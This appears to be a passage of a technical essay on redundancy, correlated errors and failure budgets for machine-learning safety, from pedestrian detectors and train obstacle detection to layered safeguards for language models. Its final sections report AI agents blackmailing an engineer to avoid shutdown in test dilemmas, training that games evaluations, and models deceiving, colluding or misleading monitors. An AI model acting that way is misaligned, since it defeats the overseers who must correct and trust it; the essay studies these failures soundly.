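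Different views of an object helped more. In another experiment, five networks each learned to recognise three-dimensional digits from a different angle. Their average error correlation was about 0.24. Each was wrong about 25% of the time, but all five were wrong together only about 3% of the time, which is lower by a factor of about eight. If their errors had been independent, all five would have failed together only about 0.1% of the time. Five networks that looked at the same images of letters were each wrong about 9% of the time and all wrong about 4% of the time, a factor of about two.

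These results show that even different inputs do not guarantee independent errors. However, the datasets were small and academic, and different views of a digit are a poor substitute for data from a real camera and lidar.

Independence between channels would greatly reduce the testing needed. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how many labelled images it would take to show directly that an automated car's perception was safer than a human driver. Their most favourable case starts from one death per 250 million kilometres on German roads. It assumes that the car must be ten times as safe, that perception may cause half of the remaining deaths, and that one image every 10 metres is enough. Even with no fatal errors, the test would need 1.5 trillion images for 95% confidence. Labelling them would cost at least €1.16 trillion.

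If two channels fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, so each channel's failure probability can be as high as the square root of the target. The estimate then falls to 52 million images. Gottschalk and colleagues get this figure by taking the square root of a probability per kilometre, whereas using a probability per image would give about 5 million. Engineers who multiply such probabilities must therefore first decide how close together two misses have to be to cause a collision.

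Most of this saving disappears if the errors are even slightly correlated. When failures are rare, the probability that both channels fail is roughly the correlation times the failure probability of one channel. A correlation of only 0.01 would leave about 37 billion images to label. With the correlations the team measured, the saving is tenfold at most.

Engineers also cannot avoid the direct test by showing that the correlation is low enough. According to the same analysis, that would take about as many images, because joint failures would be extremely rare. For a very low failure rate, the case for independence therefore has to rest not only on measurements but also on how the channels work and what could affect both.

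### Shared mistakes in language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied the answers of 71 models on one public collection of multiple-choice tests and 349 models on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first collection and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random.

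Kim and colleagues measured whether two models give the same answer when both are wrong, whereas error correlation measures whether they fail on the same questions. The difference matters for a voter that compares answers, because when both models are wrong, it can detect the problem only if their answers differ.

Buying models from different companies did not reliably prevent shared errors. One model from Google and one from Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. Across the collections, models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and other shared features.

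*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the same trend with a different measure. The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Their measure adjusts for accuracy, so it is zero when two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would. Similarity rose with capability. Question difficulty explained little of the rise, and the researchers left its cause open. If the trend continues, engineers who replace both channels with better models may get fewer errors from each channel but find that a larger share of them coincide.

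Gorbett and colleagues show that using a different model family can help very little. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion weights, using probes, which are simple classifiers that judge whether a claim is true from a model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet both probes in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With a second kind of probe, the rate was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

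The correlation has only a limited effect here because the individual error rates are high. Among families with more than one model, pairs of the first kind of probe would have jointly accepted about 5% of false claims if their errors were independent, both within and across families. Correlation added 4.9 percentage points within families and 3.8 across them, so using models from different families lowered the joint rate by only about one point. The joint rate for individual pairs on a given dataset ranged from 0.5% to 29%. Engineers would therefore do better to measure the joint errors of the two models they plan to use than to choose them by family.

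A consistency check can detect some errors that two models share, even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues give a model two opposite claims separately, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so if two models accept both, they share an error. But if both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. The check can therefore prove that two models share an error, but it cannot show that they fail independently.

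### A network and image processing on a freight train

The most detailed attempt to turn such redundancy into a failure rate is *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023), which concerns driverless freight trains that travel at up to 120 km/h. It sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3. In its design, a detection module has two channels, one using a neural network and the other using image processing without machine learning. The channels have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring. The module's voter reports an obstacle if either channel does.

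The calculation goes as follows:

1. Each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04.
2. If the misses are independent, both channels miss it with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. The train meets an obstacle or has degraded images twice a day, so one module fails dangerously about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ times an hour. (The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its own inputs.)
4. Three modules run together, and the train brakes unless all three agree that the track is clear. If the modules are independent, all three miss the obstacle with probability 0.0016³, which gives 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses an hour.

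The final figure is almost 300 times better than the target, but it assumes independence within and between the modules. To test independence within a module, Gleirscher and colleagues propose identifying the pixels essential to each channel's result and checking statistically whether the two sets are related. They report no results from this test.

The test also measures whether the two channels rely on related pixels, when it should measure whether they fail together. Two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle, so their pixel sets may be related even if the detectors rarely fail together. Conversely, one channel might rely on an obstacle's outline and the other on its texture, yet both might fail at dusk. The procedure already runs both channels on the same images, so engineers could count how often both miss an obstacle. Among 10,000 suitable images with obstacles,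 independent channels would both miss about 16, while channels with an error correlation of 0.25 would both miss about 112.

That correlation would raise a module's miss probability from 0.0016 to 0.0112. Even if the three modules remained independent of one another, the system would have about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses an hour, slightly above the target.

Independence between the modules matters even more. All three use cameras, so low sun or a dark object against a dark background could affect them together. With the paper's figures, the system can meet its target only if fewer than about 1 in 1,300 of the obstacles one module misses are also missed by both of the others. To demonstrate this directly with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 2.5 million independent encounters with obstacles without a joint miss. At two a day, one train would need more than 3,000 years, so engineers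 would have to rely on many trains or on staged and simulated tests.

Gleirscher and colleagues consider fog, snow and sandstorms as common causes. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images are useless and trigger an emergency stop. This is reasonable when the camera image is entirely white, but a light mist may hide a distant obstacle while leaving the rest of the image clear.

Existing rail standards do not allow this use of redundancy in any case. According to the paper, EN 50129, a standard for railway signalling, accepts redundancy only as protection against random hardware faults. The authors therefore propose to certify the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that lets engineers include a trained network's remaining errors in their failure model.

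### What an imperfect second channel is worth

The measured correlations mean that failure probabilities can't be multiplied as if the channels were independent, but redundancy still helps. With a correlation of 0.25, the train's two-channel module would miss obstacles about a quarter as often as a single channel.

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) report a small experiment with two different networks for recognising handwritten digits. The networks were wrong on 1.60% and 0.42% of images. They agreed on a wrong answer for 0.19% and disagreed on 1.58%. A system that stopped safely whenever they disagreed would have less than half as many undetected errors as the better network alone. This benefit is much smaller than it would be if their errors had been independent, because multiplying the two error rates shows that both would then have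 been wrong on less than 0.007% of images.

A less accurate second channel that works differently may help more than a second good network. Suppose a camera network misses 1% of pedestrians. Adding a second network that also misses 1%, with an error correlation of 0.6, leaves 0.6% of pedestrians missed by both. Adding a simple radar rule that misses 5%, with a correlation of 0.05, leaves about 0.16% missed by both. In this example, the radar rule is the better addition as long as its correlation with the camera network is below about 0.25.

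A rule that brakes for any solid object detected by radar or lidar may well have errors that correlate only weakly with the network's, because it can work without having learned what an umbrella looks like. Radar and lidar also have weaknesses, but a person is in danger only when both channels fail at the same time. The experiment with different views of digits supports this only indirectly, so engineers still have to measure how often both channels miss together, using the real sensors in the conditions where they will work.

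Such measurements can justify installing a second channel well before they justify a lower integrity level. A carmaker that reduces collisions by three quarters has made its cars safer, but it must still meet both conditions for decomposition before it can reduce the rigour of its work on the network.

### Monitors that learned from the same data

A monitor trained on the same data as the model can still protect against some faults. Suppose a carmaker trains a camera network and a lidar monitor on recordings from the same journeys. If dirt covers the camera, the monitor can stop the car, so the pair may be redundant for a requirement about camera failures.

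The requirement to stop for pedestrians is broader. If nobody on those journeys carried an umbrella, both networks may miss people who do. A different sensor does not necessarily solve this, because each network must learn which patterns in its sensor's data mean a person. The labels can also carry one sensor's weakness to the other. If people draw boxes on the camera images and software copies them to the lidar data, a pedestrian in dark clothes at night may have no label in either. The monitor could then learn to ignore people its own sensor clearly detected.

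Such a monitor counts as a second channel for a requirement only if it can meet that requirement alone and no plausible fault in the shared data would make both channels fail. The carmaker might achieve this by adding a fixed rule that brakes for any solid object in the path, regardless of the lidar network's output. The rule would then provide the independent protection and would have to satisfy all the conditions set out for the shuttle's monitor. Without the rule, the learned monitor may still prevent many accidents, but the camera network's data, training and inference would all have to stay at ASIL D.

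## Dividing a numerical failure budget among the stages

Without a redundant channel, a carmaker has to keep data, training and inference at the full integrity level. It can still divide a failure budget among them, choosing shares that together meet the target.

### Adding the shares

Suppose a detector may miss at most 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and its engineers divide this limit as follows:

- Training data: 4 in 100,000
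- Learned model: 4 in 100,000
- Inference: 2 in 100,000

Let D, M and I be the events that a fault in the data, the model or inference causes a miss. Then

P(D or M or I) ≤ P(D) + P(M) + P(I)

If every team keeps to its share, the sum is at most the target of 10 in 100,000, whether or not the events are independent. A miss with two causes is counted twice, so the sum can be higher than the true probability of a miss but never lower. If all three teams use their full shares, the true probability is between 4 in 100,000, when the causes overlap as much as possible, and 10 in 100,000, when they never overlap. The list of causes must be complete, because the sum leaves out any miss that has none of them.

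Dividing the budget gives each stage a stricter limit than the whole detector has. Two redundant channels with independent failures could meet the same target if each missed 1 pedestrian in 100. The learned model's share is 250 times as strict as that limit. Adding a stage to the chain makes the other shares smaller, whereas adding an independent channel would allow each channel to fail more often.

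Smaller shares need more testing too. Engineers who see no failures in n independent trials can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. They would need about 30,000 failure-free trials for the undivided limit, 75,000 for a share of 4 in 100,000 and 150,000 for a share of 2 in 100,000. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, add that when a safety argument relies on several test results, the permitted chance of error has to be divided among them. To be 95% confident about all three shares at once, the engineers would need about 102,000 trials for each of the larger shares and 205,000 for the smallest.

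### From flight hours to a single sign

Pai works through a budget for the system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs. He adapts the system from *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) and corrects parts of its fault tree. The pilots are still the main protection against passing a sign, so a faulty alert has only minor effects. Aviation guidance allows such a failure a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour.

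The alert can fail because of the equipment that displays it, other hardware, or the learned component. Any one of these can cause the failure by itself, so their shares are added to get the total. Errors in conventional software could also stop the alert, but Pai follows aviation practice and gives them no share, so the total is right only if rigorous development has removed them.

The derivation for missed signs goes as follows:

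1. Missed signs receive a share of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight.
2. An aircraft meets two signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the share to 2 × 10⁻⁴.
3. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, and the system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. A pilot who reacts in 3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the system examines 12 images.
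4. The system confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 images contain a detection, so it misses the sign if the network fails on 7 or more.
5. If the network fails on each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of missing the sign is the sum of C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images from 12.
6. This sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which reduces the probability of a missed sign to about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

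Pai states the halved limit per flight, but halving makes sense only if the limit applies to each sign. The chance of missing at least one of two signs is then at most the sum of their two limits, 4 × 10⁻⁴.

Pai writes that Dmitriev and colleagues required only 5 detections and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 per image, using an approximation he considers poorly justified. With those values, his formula gives about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the halved limit.

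The network may therefore fail on 1 image in 10, even though the system may miss only 1 sign in 5,000. The network's limit can be looser because Pai treats the images as partly redundant, so step 5 requires independence, which the division into shares did not.

### Twelve views of the same sign

Pai assumes that the camera works normally, that nothing else in view looks like the sign, that the images arrive intact and that the conversion software does not distort them. With each assumption, he allocates none of the failure budget to one possible cause of failure. He considers only missed signs and leaves false detections to later work.

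The hardest assumption to accept is that the images are independent, because the camera takes all 12 in little more than a second. Pai acknowledges that they are correlated. He says he assumes independence only to set requirements, and that engineers must verify the finished component on realistic sequences, which include the correlation.

At an airport where 2 approaches in 100 have a low sun behind the sign, the detector that misses only signs with such glare fails on an average of 2% of images, well within the permitted 10%. Pai's formula predicts that it will miss about one sign in a million, but it misses 1 in 50, 100 times the limit, because glare spoils all 12 images together. Pai's claim that his requirements meet the safety objective by construction therefore holds for the per-image requirement only if the images are independent.

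Testing whole approaches would reveal the problem, but it takes a lot of data. Pai calculates that 26,393 independent samples would be enough to measure the network's failure rate per image to within 0.012, with 99.9% probability. Twelve images from one approach do not count as 12 independent samples. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate per sign is within the limit, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign.

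Patel and Jung measured how much the choice of unit affects test results. They used the public driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes, and lidar detectors that reject their own uncertain detections. They set the rejection threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and tested whether it kept wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. Of 240 tests, 168 gave a definite answer when they counted every frame as independent, but only 5 did when they counted each continuous recording once.

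Verifying even a limit of 1 in 100 requires at least 299 independent recordings without an error, and the nuScenes validation set contains 150. The learned model's share of 4 in 100,000 would require 500 times as many recordings as that set contains.

### Model error, scope and test labels

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, divide a failure budget for a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. They want 99.99% confidence that the probability of the component missing a sign without giving a warning is at most 0.002. If testing were the only consideration, the network would pass with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 test images.

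They then make two deductions. The first is for use outside the intended scope, for example when the car crosses into France or when Germany redesigns its stop signs. Nobody can test a representative sample of out-of-scope use, so they assume that the network always fails there. In their example, they use fleet records and expert judgement to estimate the probability of such use at 0.0005. This estimate rises over time as roads and signs change, so a budget that is met today may be exceeded in a few years.

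The second deduction is for wrong labels in the test data, which are assumed to occur at a rate of 0.001. A wrong label can hide a miss, and images that are hard for people to label are often hard for the network too. Kläs and colleagues therefore don't assume that the two kinds of error are independent, and treat every wrong label as a hidden miss. With this deduction alone, the network must miss fewer than 64 signs instead of 149.

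With both deductions, the budget is approximately

measured misses + label faults + use outside scope ≤ 0.002

This leaves 0.0005 for measured misses, or about 25 in 100,000 images by the same kind of calculation.

Runtime checks can free up part of the budget. In the example, a monitor catches 85 of about 200 misses, but Kläs and colleagues credit it with catching only 30% to keep their confidence level. They measure the rate on the network's own misses, so they don't have to assume that the monitor and the network fail independently. A GPS check can also detect when the car has left Germany, which they assume accounts for half of the use outside the scope.

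| What the engineers take into account | Misses allowed in testing, with perfect labels | With 0.001 label faults |
|---|---|---|
| Test results only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| Also use outside the scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| Also the monitor | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| Also the GPS check | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

These shares do not correspond to data, model and inference. The label faults are in the test data, so they affect how well engineers can measure the network, not how well it works. Faults in the training data have no separate share because any misses they cause are already included in the measured misses.

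Kläs and colleagues leave biased and incomplete datasets to later work. A follow-up, *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (2023), explains how to argue that test data are unseen, representative and correctly labelled. It keeps the principle that engineers should estimate the remaining weaknesses in the data and include them in the test result.

### Shares for driving conditions

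Another way to divide a failure rate is by situation. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate a component's failure probability separately for each combination of conditions, such as weather and time of day, and weight it by how often that combination occurs:

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure in that situation)

In one test by Herd and colleagues, a detector found 65% of people overall. In fog at dawn or dusk it found 5 of 22, and they estimated its probability of success there at 25%, with high uncertainty. This weakness barely affects the overall figure because those conditions produced only 17 of the 8,549 misses. For someone who commutes through a foggy valley, the car would be much less safe than the average suggests.

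One advantage of dividing the budget among situations rather than stages is that each case belongs to exactly one situation, so the contributions add up to the total without overlap. The contributions also depend on where people drive, and engineers can update them from fleet records without changing the model.

Patel and Jung found that engineers cannot assume a limit met in one situation will hold in another. In the analysis by frames, some thresholds still met a limit of 1 wrong detection in 100 after conditions changed, but they kept at most 29% of the correct detections. A detector can stay within a budget for wrong detections while missing most cars, so it needs a separate budget for missed cars.

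### Data faults and the inputs that trigger them

A share for the training data is hard to interpret because a dataset doesn't fail from time to time. It either contains pedestrians with umbrellas or it doesn't. Kläs and colleagues, like Pai, give systematic faults a probability by estimating how often they will become active in use. For a known gap in the data, this is

P(miss due to the gap) = P(input of the missing kind) × P(model misses such an input because of the gap)

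Suppose 2% of the pedestrians a car meets carry umbrellas, and the detector misses half of them because its training images included no pedestrians with umbrellas. This gap in the data then causes a miss in 1% of encounters, which is 250 times the failure rate of 4 in 100,000 allotted to the data.

Both probabilities depend on more than the dataset, since the first also depends on where people use the car and the second on how developers train the model. The data team therefore cannot check its share of the failure budget until someone has trained a model, and testing that model also tests the training.

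Developers could train the model twice, with and without umbrella images, and compare the misses. The difference estimates how much the gap contributes for that network and method. This works only for gaps that somebody has thought of, and adding up their contributions puts no upper limit on what the unknown gaps contribute.

The share could instead mean the probability that the dataset has a serious gap. A share of 4 in 100,000 would then allow one such dataset in 25,000. No company builds enough datasets to check this. The low probability also wouldn't help people who live where a car trained on that one dataset drives, since they would face the gap every time it rained.

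### Misses with several causes

Even after a miss, engineers may be unable to assign it to a single stage. Epidemiologists have a similar problem with disease. In the framework that *Sufficient component cause simulations* describes, a disease occurs only when several causes are present together, so removing any one of them would have prevented the case. The shares of cases due to each cause can therefore add up to more than 100%, as *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out.

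Imagine 100 missed pedestrians:

- 30 misses result from the lack of umbrella images alone.
- 20 result from a detection threshold that the engineers set too high for inference.
- 50 need both causes, because the network detects these people only faintly and a lower threshold would have been enough.

Better data would prevent 80 of the 100 misses and a lower threshold would prevent 70, so the two shares add up to 150%. Quantisation can also cause misses of this kind if the original model's margin was narrow.

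The sum for successive steps still works, because counting a miss twice can only overstate the total. The data team has to count 80 misses against its share, and the inference team 70. If each team assigns the 50 joint misses to the other, they will report only 30 and 20, and the budget will include only half of the 100 actual misses.

Rescaling the shares to add up to 100% does not solve this. *SETA* (2026), a method for finding faults in systems with several AI components, rescales its blame scores in this way. Rescaling 80 and 70 gives 53% for the data and 47% for the threshold. These figures might help a team decide what to examine first, but better data would still prevent 80 misses, not 53. The epidemiological paper instead gives each combination of causes its own weight. A failure budget could do the same, with a separate share for joint misses, which both teams would be responsible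 for reducing.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found errors caused jointly by several components in a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model builds possible captions from them, and a ranking component chooses one. One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't there. The detector had suggested the word with a low score, the language model had put it in an implausible sentence, and the ranking component had chosen that sentence.

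The researchers paid people to correct each component's output by hand, and then to judge the final captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranking component | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The separate improvements add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything. Dividing the errors between components would therefore have worked fairly well on average, but it could be wrong for a single picture. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, correcting the list of words made the caption worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. After every correction, 13.1% of captions were still unsatisfactory, so a budget divided among only these three corrections would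 have left those failures out.

The captioning study concerns parts of a running system. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. It defines a stage's effect as the difference between how the model behaves and how it would behave if that stage's updates had never happened. Retraining without each stage in turn would take a lot of compute, so the paper estimates the effect from records of the training run.

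The method can identify the stage at which a model learned to rely on a misleading pattern, which helps developers decide what to repair. It is less suitable for dividing a failure budget, because its estimate adds up the effects of separate training steps, an approximation that leaves out interactions between them. Its definition of responsibility also allows more than one stage to be responsible for the same failure. Without pretraining, a language model could hardly write a sentence, so pretraining is partly responsible for nearly every harmful reply, including those that fine-tuning also helped to cause.

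### Which shares engineers can measure

| Share | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the trained model | Tests on independent, representative inputs | Low limits need very many recordings |
| Changes and faults at inference | Comparison with the verified model's answers, and hardware failure rates | Rare changes need many comparisons |
| Label faults in test data | Several people label the same images | They may all make the same mistake |
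| Use outside the scope | Fleet records and expert estimates | Future conditions may differ from past ones |
| Training data alone | Retraining with and without a known gap | Unknown gaps, and results that depend on the model |

The limit for deployed models is already a small budget of this kind. Engineers add the rate of changed answers to the verified model's error rate, which works because both rates describe outputs they can observe.

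Label faults can use up a failure budget even when the detector is good. If 1 test label in 1,000 is wrong and engineers count each wrong label as a hidden miss, they cannot show that a detector meets a target of 1 miss in 10,000, however few misses they measure. They would have to recheck the labels until fewer than 1 in 10,000 could be wrong, or find a less pessimistic way to account for the wrong ones.

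The share for use outside the scope depends partly on judgement. Engineers can measure how often a GPS check detects that a car has left the country. But Kläs and colleagues know of no sound way to measure how well more general detectors recognise unfamiliar inputs, because nobody has a representative sample of them. They recommend installing such detectors as a final safeguard but leaving them out of the calculation.

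The engineers who gave 4, 4 and 2 in 100,000 to data, model and inference would do better to divide their target according to what they can observe. For example, they could allow 6 in 100,000 for the trained model's errors, 2 for changes and faults at inference, 1 for use outside the scope and 1 for wrong test labels. The training data would still have requirements for content and origin but no share of the target, and any miss the data caused would count toward the trained model's share.

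## Data filtering, alignment training and runtime safeguards in language models

Leading language model developers describe their safety work as layers of protection rather than shares of a failure budget. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a 2026 report from an AI governance research organisation, sorts safeguards against misuse into five kinds. Developers filter dangerous text out of the pretraining data and use later training to change how the model behaves. They evaluate the model before release and use the results to help decide on what terms to release it. Once the product is running, they monitor its use and control who has access.

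Evaluation is a barrier in the development process, like independent testing of a pedestrian detector. The other layers could be redundant protections for the finished product only if each can achieve the safety goal alone.

### Three hazards and what each layer can prevent

The answer depends on the hazard. In a case of misuse, a stranger asks a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. In a case of accidental harm, a nurse asks for a drug dose and gets a wrong one. In a case of misalignment, a model works around a restriction to finish a task, against its developers' intentions. The table applies the first condition for decomposition to these invented cases.

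| Layer | Misuse | Accidental harm | Misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Yes, if the model lacks the knowledge and cannot look it up | No, because removing text does not supply the right dose | No, though it may make misbehaviour less likely |
| Alignment training | Yes, if the model refuses every such request | Only where the model can tell that it is unsure | No, because misalignment is a failure of this training |
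| Classifier or monitor that can block | Yes, if it recognises the request or the answer | Only with a separate source for the right dose | Yes, if it recognises the action in time |
| Isolation from the internet | No, because the answer itself is the danger | No | Yes, for harm to outside systems |

Misuse is the most favourable case for redundancy between stages because the requirement is to prevent an output. Detecting a pedestrian depends on every stage working, whereas a dangerous answer reaches the user only if the model has the knowledge, the model doesn't refuse to share it, and the classifier misses it. In aviation's terms, these three failures are members of one failure set. Data filtering can be one of the safeguards even though a dataset takes no action, because a model that lacks the knowledge doesn't need to act to be safe.

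This is a real but narrow exception to the argument that the stages are successive steps. O'Brien and colleagues found that a search tool can remove the first protection. The model's knowledge and its tendency to share it also depend on the same weights, so a server that loads the wrong version could lose both protections at once. All three layers also depend on a list of dangerous subjects, and an omission from it can defeat them all, like a gap in a car's operating-domain specification. Engineers would therefore have to develop the list with the full rigour that the original requirement demands.

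When harm is accidental, a second language model may repeat the first one's wrong dose. A fixed table of maximum doses, which pharmacists maintain, would be a better second channel for catching overdoses because it does not depend on what either model learned.

If a model is misaligned, protection has to come from outside its alignment training. A monitor or an isolated computer can provide it, as long as the model cannot disable or mislead that safeguard.

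### Ten layers with a shared weakness

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, calculate how much layering safety techniques could help. Suppose a developer has ten techniques, each meant to be sufficient alone and each failing one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.1¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰. If the failures are perfectly correlated, the probability is 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

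Even a small overlap in failures removes most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose that a tenth of each technique's failures come from one condition that defeats all ten. That condition arises in 1 case in 100, so the probability of total failure is about 0.01. This is 100 million times the probability if the techniques were independent, and no better than the protection from two independent techniques.

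Dung and Mai then ask which conditions could defeat which techniques. They consider seven techniques:

- **RLHF** (reinforcement learning from human feedback) rewards a model for answers that people prefer.
- **RLAIF** uses another AI model as the judge, with written principles to guide it.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation** trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor.
- **Debate** has two models argue opposite sides before a human judge and rewards the winner.
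- **Representation engineering** finds internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens it.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person divide a hard task among weaker models, then trains a stronger model on the results.

In the table, "yes" means that the condition gives the technique a non-negligible chance of failing.

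| Technique | Safety costs too much | Very high or sudden capability | Early deception | AIs collude | Emergent misalignment | Judging is as hard as doing | Training generalises badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
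| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The first three techniques fit easily into the usual sequence of pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. They share five of the seven failure modes, and RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation also share a sixth. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three techniques alone carries high risk. They recommend prioritising techniques that fail in different conditions, even over more dependable ones. For the same reason, a simple radar rule can complement a camera network better than a second good network would.

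Their most practical suggestion is to combine debate with representation engineering. According to the table, only bad generalisation threatens both. In most of the other conditions, only one of the two is expected to hold, so they cover each other's weaknesses but provide little redundancy. Nobody has yet shown that debate works with the usual training sequence.

The analysis rests on theoretical judgement, and Dung and Mai call it highly exploratory. They assign no probabilities, so two techniques with the same "yes" could fail together often or almost never. The paper's text also contradicts its table in places. For example, the text describes iterated amplification as prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as prone to neither.

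Most of these techniques also shape the same weights. A developer who trains a model with RLHF and then with RLAIF still has one model, with no separate safeguard if it misbehaves. The multiplication that gives 10⁻¹⁰ requires ten protections that can each act when the others have failed. Dung and Mai leave monitoring out of their comparison but consider it a promising addition, partly because it works so differently from the techniques they compare.

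### How far alignment training carries over

Six of the seven techniques can fail if a model generalises badly from its training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on this problem. The experiments used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could do something unethical to achieve its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, misbehaved in 22% of them before the researchers fine-tuned it on various datasets.

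| Added training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its values | 30 million | About 3% |
| More of these explained examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% or less |

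The last dataset looked least like the test, because the person faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. It worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that closely resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. Training on near-copies of the test improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour in audits of other situations. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect while doing little to reduce it. In terms of dependent failures, the near-copies link the training to the test, so a good test result is weak evidence of good behaviour in other situations.

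Anthropic had seen this problem in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such near-copies, almost never chose blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near-copies.

Other experiments used documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, and stories about AIs behaving well. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of training on the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. Alignment training can therefore carry over to quite different situations, but how well depends on the kind of data.

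It also depends on the running system. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, which had been enough for a chatbot but not for an agent that could send emails. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so a developer who changes one word in the standing instructions may weaken the effect of the training.

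Training before alignment fine-tuning also affects a model's values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about the intended behaviour, and found that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values depending on which documents they had seen. A requirement on the fine-tuning data alone therefore cannot determine the model's values, and engineers would have to verify the whole sequence of training.

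These results come from a limited set of tests, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out that a model that passes every test would still take harmful action in some situations. They also do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. Their percentages come from artificial dilemmas, so engineers cannot treat them as failure rates in ordinary use.

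### One model family at several stages

Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and reviewed the requests in the advice data and rewrote the responses to fit the constitution. The rewriting mattered most; a model trained on unrewritten responses misbehaved in 19% of the test dilemmas.

The set-up is open to common-cause failure, because writer, reviewer and student models from one family may all overlook the same kind of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues found signs of this in another experiment. They selected training examples with a model similar to Claude, the same one that scored answers during reinforcement learning. This worked even worse than the filter that had reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. They believe the scoring model had a poor sense of what good behaviour looked like in such dilemmas, which Claude also handled badly.

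However, the rewriting shows that review can still be useful when the writer and reviewer come from the same model family. The reviewer was given the relevant part of the constitution, so it could compare each response with a standard that people had written. Ghanem recommends this kind of difference between a builder and a checker. The team also chose Claude Sonnet 4 as the writer over Claude Opus 4, which was more prone to misbehaviour. This was a sensible precaution because a model can pass on traits through data that look harmless.

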